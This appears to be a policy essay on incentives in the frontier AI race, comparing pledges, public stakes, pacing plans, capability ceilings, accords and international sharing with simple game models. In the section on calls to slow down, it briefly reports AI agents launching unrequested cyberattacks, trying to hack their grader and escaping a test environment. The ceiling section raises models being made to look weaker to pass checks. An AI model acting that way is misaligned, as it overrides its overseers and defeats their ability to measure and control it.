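OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June 2026, but it's unclear whether the promise stands. Altman's new operating principles, published that April in *Our principles* (2026), omit the promise, as Euronews (2026) noted. Altman wrote only that OpenAI expected to need periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. He also wrote that OpenAI would be open about when and why its principles changed, which gives rivals some warning but nothing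 they can rely on. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes similar commitments to humanity from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and examines ways to enforce them. Such commitments are hard for a rival to enforce because they don't specify what the rival is owed.

### Pledging the winnings

The Windfall Clause, proposed in 2020, would have developers commit in advance to give much of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which developers take less care in order to win.

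A pledge makes winning less profitable, but it also gives the winner less to lose in a disaster. If developers saw the gift as money thrown away, these two effects would cancel and nobody would take more care. The clause works because a developer that loses the race still gets something it values when the winner gives money to, say, medical research. The 2021 model measures this with "donation enmity", which is 0 if a developer likes the gift as much as keeping the money and 1 if it considers the gift as bad as a disaster. If the winner pledges a share τ of the prize and donation enmity is *d*, the enmity between developers is multiplied by

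(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*).

The table applies this to three evenly matched developers that start at full enmity and know one another's capabilities. The prize is set at 90 and donation enmity at 0.4.

| Share of the prize pledged | Enmity between developers | Chance of disaster | What each developer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 75% | 7.5 |
| Half | 0.63 | 61% | 16.5 |
| Nine tenths | 0.16 | 21% | 40.7 |
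| All | 0 | 0% | 54 |

Developers gain by giving the prize away because a race would probably destroy it. In this example, they would agree to pledge everything even if they valued the gift only about 8 percent as much as keeping the money. They have less reason to pledge when the race is less dangerous. In the 2021 model's standard example, with two developers and a 23 percent chance of disaster, they would pledge everything only if they valued the gift at least about 60 percent as much as keeping the money.

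The small effect of pledging half is a problem for the original proposal, which covers only extremely large profits. A developer that expects to lead the industry without making that much would race for the whole prize. The 2021 model excludes this case by assuming that the winner's profits are always large enough to be covered.

Developers also have to be willing to sign. The clause could take effect only once every competitor has joined, so nobody risks pledging alone. The leader may still refuse if it is so far ahead that it can take complete care and win anyway, because signing would only lose it money. A leader with a smaller lead can gain from signing. Suppose everyone knows who is ahead, and without a clause the leader would choose a care level of 0.5, which means a one-in-two chance of disaster. A pledge of 62.5 percent would be enough for it to take complete care, and its expected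 gain would rise from 45 to 67.5.

The most serious objection is that the winner might not pay. A company that had just built the most powerful technology in the world might be able to obstruct a lawsuit. In the 2021 model, developers gain so much from a working clause that they have a strong reason to find a way to bind themselves, and they would rarely want to leave it once they learned who was ahead. But these incentives apply only until the race ends. Afterwards the danger has passed, and the winner no longer gains anything from the pledge.

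### Shares for the public

Handing over the shares before the race ended would make it harder for the winner to go back on its pledge. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government 5 percent of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI would donate the shares to a public wealth fund, and other American AI companies would give similar stakes (The Next Web, *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn*, 2026). The reports named Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants, but none had commented publicly. By late September OpenAI was reportedly seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026), which would make the same stake worth about $70 billion.

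This would share the prize with citizens but not with rivals. It would not make anyone race less, however large the stake, because a shareholder shares the costs as well as the gains. In the simple contest, A stops at 20 because spending another dollar would win it less than a dollar on average. If the public owns 5 percent of A, another dollar costs the other shareholders 95 cents and brings them 95 percent of what it did before, so A still stops at 20. The same is true at 50 percent, the rate of the one-time stock tax Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed for large AI companies.

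A large public stake could also slow the race if the shares came with votes. A fund that owned half of every American developer would gain little when one of them beat another, and it could vote for all of them to slow down. OpenAI's offer is too small for that, and the company's nonprofit foundation already has legal control. The fund would still lose if a Chinese developer won.

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* says the talks about a government stake in OpenAI are very preliminary and that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. It raises the objection that the government would own part of a company whose models it can hold back for safety reasons. An official who delayed a release would lower the value of a public asset. One reply is that the government already has a financial interest in OpenAI's profits, because it taxes corporate profits at 21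 percent. Axios also suggests that the international forum Altman had proposed for setting AI standards could let the government invest without regulating OpenAI so directly. One investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that the offer looked like a political move to win the administration's favour.

### The calls to slow down

The September 2026 calls for a slower pace are more direct attempts to change the race. Amodei made his because AI systems had been speeding up the development of their successors since roughly that summer, and because of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. In that incident, a large group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or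 two, if developers spent it on safety, could greatly reduce the risk.

Gan's model gives some support to that estimate if the limit binds everyone. His best common rule with a delay of at most a year lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. A two-year delay would lengthen the model's takeoff period from 18 to 42 months, which would put the risk between 12 and 33 percent.

Anthropic has agreed to admit outside evaluators, who would have offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Amodei's plan would start with an agreement among developers in democratic countries and then involve China and other authoritarian states. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes how Amodei ranked the possible international agreements by difficulty. From easiest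 to hardest, they are a ban on obviously dangerous uses (such as making biological weapons), testing of models before release, a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves, and a general pause.

None of this would pool any of the prize. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A common rule can work without narrowing the gap between winning and losing, but a developer that is behind has less reason to accept one, because the leader stays ahead if everyone moves at the same limited speed. In Gan's calibration, a developer one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 percent of the time, so on a prize of 90 it expects 49.5 and each rival about 20. Rivals might still sign because they fear a catastrophe, but those who think the risk is low would be giving up their chance to catch up. A pool could compensate them,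 but nobody proposed one in September.

Each developer also wants the others to slow down first. Lawfare quotes one leading company as expecting to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". The Windfall Clause uses a similar condition to protect developers from signing alone. But a company whose restraint depends on everyone else's can wait indefinitely, and nobody had set a date for all the leading developers to begin.

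Some evidence suggests that developers will slow down alone for short periods. OpenAI paused model training after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios, and did so again in September after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. OpenAI said the second pause hurt its competitive position. Both pauses were responses to its own accidents, so they are weak evidence of whether it would wait for a rival.

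Cooperation has been easiest on safety information, but even there it has been fragile. By mid-September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The antitrust exemption then before Congress would cover the sharing of data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026). This is pre-competitive research at most, and although it could make all three companies safer, it would not reduce their incentive to win.

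The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had almost agreed to test each other's systems before that summer's security incidents. The deal reached the contracts stage and then collapsed. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, argues that any voluntary safety agreement will run into the same problem. That is too strong, since the two companies did test each other's released models in 2025. But the failure is a bad sign for a benefit-sharing pool, which would require far more of the companies than testing.

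Critics such as Aidan Gomez of Cohere worry most about who would write the rules. Amodei responds by proposing to involve governments, and he wants them to require other developers to accept evaluators too. That would help only if the evaluators' standards were public. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that without published measures, independent auditing would remain a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" step. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford scholar of technology regulation, called coordination among companies and governments "highly unrealistic" at present. She would rather hold companies responsible for the risks they create and limit their access to electricity and water.

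### A ceiling on capability

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting how capable AI may become, rather than how fast it improves. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should agree on how far AI may surpass people. A developer could pass each threshold only after showing that it had enough safeguards. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved.

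A ceiling would leave developers with the same reason to hurry until they reached it. The next reward would then go to whoever first satisfied the examiners. Developers would compete to build better safeguards, on which they spend too little in Gan's model, if the examination were hard to fool, but would otherwise compete to pass it with as little effort as possible.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower scores are better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to improve without a stronger model, which makes it useful for comparing developers that want to score well. But under a ceiling, a developer might want its model to seem weaker than it is, and it is easy to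 make a model predict text worse. Developers can also make a model much more useful by giving it tools and further training, without improving its perplexity.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a developer that broke it. The proposal also deliberately does not change the prize, because OpenAI argues that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. This is the best argument against pooling, since a consortium that removed every reason to compete would also leave customers with little protection from it.

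### The White House accord

The most official arrangement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the Trump administration's name for AI). President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

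- controls on a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including its potential to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor that checks them independently
- a committee of independent directors that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

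The accord fails the gap test because the signatories share safety practices but keep their earnings. It also sets no limit on speed. Basu summarises its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". It covers the best-known American developers but no Chinese ones. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements, so a company that ignored it would risk only embarrassment and the president's displeasure. That displeasure may matter a good deal to a company that sells to the government.

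Supporters can reply that the accord was never meant to end the race. Amodei called it only "a start", and its signatories accept that governments may later turn the measures into law. The accord may be more useful to a future consortium than its terms suggest. Outside auditors who already worked inside every leading American developer could later check a speed limit or a pool, provided their contracts allowed them to report on capability research as well as safety.

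### Sharing between states

Governments are also competing for military power and independence, which they can't easily divide. Suppose two states race for a technology that brings the winner 60 in economic gains and a military lead worth 30 to the winner and −30 to the loser. The winner gets 90 and the loser −30, a gap of 120, and in the simple contest each state spends 30 on speed. If they agree to split the economic gains equally, the winner gets 60 and the loser 0. The gap falls to 60, and each state still spends 15, half as much as before, even though they share all the economic gains.

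Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, summarise a report by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. They distinguish three things that a leading state or company could share with other countries: resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data and staff training; access to finished systems, for instance at lower prices in poorer countries; and financial proceeds, perhaps through a global fund that held shares in AI companies and paid out the dividends.

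One proposed motive for sharing is to calm the race by making losing seem less harmful. Sharing resources, access or money would differ a great deal in whether it could do this. Resources give the recipient a better chance of winning, so they can turn a bystander into a competitor. Access gives a losing state some of the economic gains, but the winner can cut it off later, so a state that fears depending on a rival may race just as hard. Money is the most flexible for the recipient and comes closest to a pool, especially if the recipient owns the shares outright, but it doesn't reduce the winner's military lead.

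Who receives the benefits matters as much as what they receive. Most calls for benefit sharing aim to help countries that can't build frontier AI themselves. Cheaper access may do those countries a lot of good, but it doesn't change how hard the United States and China compete. To weaken that competition, the two would have to share with each other. Clare and colleagues warn that geopolitical rivalry makes leading states selective about whom they share with, so the sharing that would most reduce the race is the least likely to happen.

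They also warn that wider access to powerful systems could enable misuse and increase competitive pressure. They suggest that defensive uses, such as better cybersecurity and early detection of pandemics, carry less risk. They list slower progress at the frontier as another possible drawback of moving scarce resources away from the leaders, though anyone who thinks the race is too fast would count that as a benefit.

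### Joint projects among states

Researchers at Oxford have published a blueprint for a joint AI project among middle powers, countries that have some ability in AI but trail the United States and China. Members would share what the project produced, as the Airbus partners did. As with Airbus, the obvious objection is that pooling resources could add another competitor to the race.

The simple contest shows when this would happen. While A, B and C spend 60 between them, a fourth developer's first dollar raises its chance of winning the 90 by one in sixty, which is worth $1.50. If its dollars achieve half as much as the leaders' do, the first is worth 75 cents and it stays out. If several such countries combine their staff and computing power and become three quarters as effective as the leaders, their first dollar is worth $1.12, so they enter.

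A weak entrant raises total spending on speed, measured by what it achieves, only from 60 to about 62, and the leaders each cut back slightly, to about 19. If the new project became as effective as the leaders, total spending would rise to 67.5. The middle powers could reply that a credible project of their own would give them a say in any later agreement, and that they want to avoid depending on foreign companies. Those are good reasons to build one, but not to expect a slower race.

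A joint laboratory run by the United States and China would include the two states most likely to win the race. If both could fully use everything it built, neither would gain a lead over the other from it. But each could still keep a hidden project, which would benefit from the joint laboratory's discoveries as well as its own.

The gain from a hidden project depends on how much computing power each state holds back. Suppose both have the same amount, their findings add up completely, and progress follows Gan's formula. If each gives half of its computing power to the joint laboratory and one secretly uses the rest for research, the cheater progresses about 22 percent faster than the laboratory. If each gives nine tenths, the cheater is only about 3 percent faster. The best defence against hidden models is therefore to put nearly all the computing power into the joint laboratory. But inspectors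 would have to confirm that each state had declared everything it owned, and both states would find it hard to give up control of so much computing power, which their companies and armed forces also need.

A laboratory that held 90% of the two states' combined computing power would also move about a third faster than either state could alone at full effort. Without a limit on its speed, it would end the race but reach the dangerous technology sooner. It would also be an attractive target for spies, and a state that left could take the latest methods with it.

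The political scientist James Fearon's phrase "AI cartel" suggests a looser bargain, in which the leading states restrain their competition and keep their own projects. No court has the authority to forbid such a bargain, as one could with American companies, or to enforce it, so the states would have to rely on the threat to start racing again. Slowing down would also draw in competitors. If A, B and C cut their combined spending from 60 to 20, the first dollar spent by the developer that is half as effective is worth $2.25 instead of 75 cents, so it enters. A cartel that starts with every likely winner would have to keep adding members, or use its control of advanced chips to keep others out. Excluded countries would have good reason to see it as a way for two powers to hold on to their lead.

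### A satellite precedent

Intelsat, the international satellite consortium founded in 1964, is the best precedent for governments sharing the ownership of a new technology. The United States was far ahead in communications satellites, and an American company, Comsat, managed the system and at first owned 61 percent of it. Eleven countries signed at the start, and more than a hundred eventually joined. Under the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, each member's ownership share was based on how much it used the system.

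Two features of this arrangement would suit frontier AI. First, the leader joined because it received a large initial share, which fits the earlier result that an equal split is a bad deal for whoever is ahead. Second, each member's share of the returns depended on use. A member could not increase its share by developing better satellites than the others, so sharing the returns did not recreate a race.

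Intelsat's members were mostly customers. Few of them could have built and launched a satellite system in 1964, so the agreement did not have to stop close rivals from competing. The Soviet Union, the other leading space power, stayed out and helped set up a separate organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat was also meant to spread satellite communication quickly. Intelsat shows that a leader will share ownership with countries it wants as customers and allies, but in frontier AI the United States and China would have to share with each other.

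The table compares the arrangements. The pooled share includes only what competing developers or states would divide among themselves, not money for the public or for good causes.

| Arrangement | Pooled share | Coverage | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter promise | 0 | One company, and only when it is behind | None; OpenAI decides when it applies |
| Windfall Clause | 0; the winner gives a share to good causes | Every developer, if it starts only when all have signed | A contract that the winner might evade |
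| 5 percent public stake | 0; citizens receive 5 percent | American developers that agree to it | Ownership of shares |
| Amodei's pacing plan | 0 | Democratic countries first, then others | Evaluators inside each company; no agreed penalty |
| OpenAI's capability limits | 0 | Every frontier developer, in principle | Not specified |
| White House accord | 0 | Five American developers and Nvidia | Auditors; no legal penalty |
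| International benefit sharing | Usually 0, unless rival states are recipients | Mostly countries outside the race | Depends on the giver, except for shares already transferred |
| Middle-power project | All of the joint project's gains, among its members | Leaves out the United States and China | An agreement among members |
| US–China joint laboratory | Up to 1 for economic gains, if neither keeps a rival project | The two leading states | Inspection of computing power |
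| Cartel of leading states | Whatever the members agree | The leaders, until others catch up | The threat to resume racing |
| Intelsat | All of the system's returns, divided by use | Most Western countries, but not the Soviet Union | A treaty |
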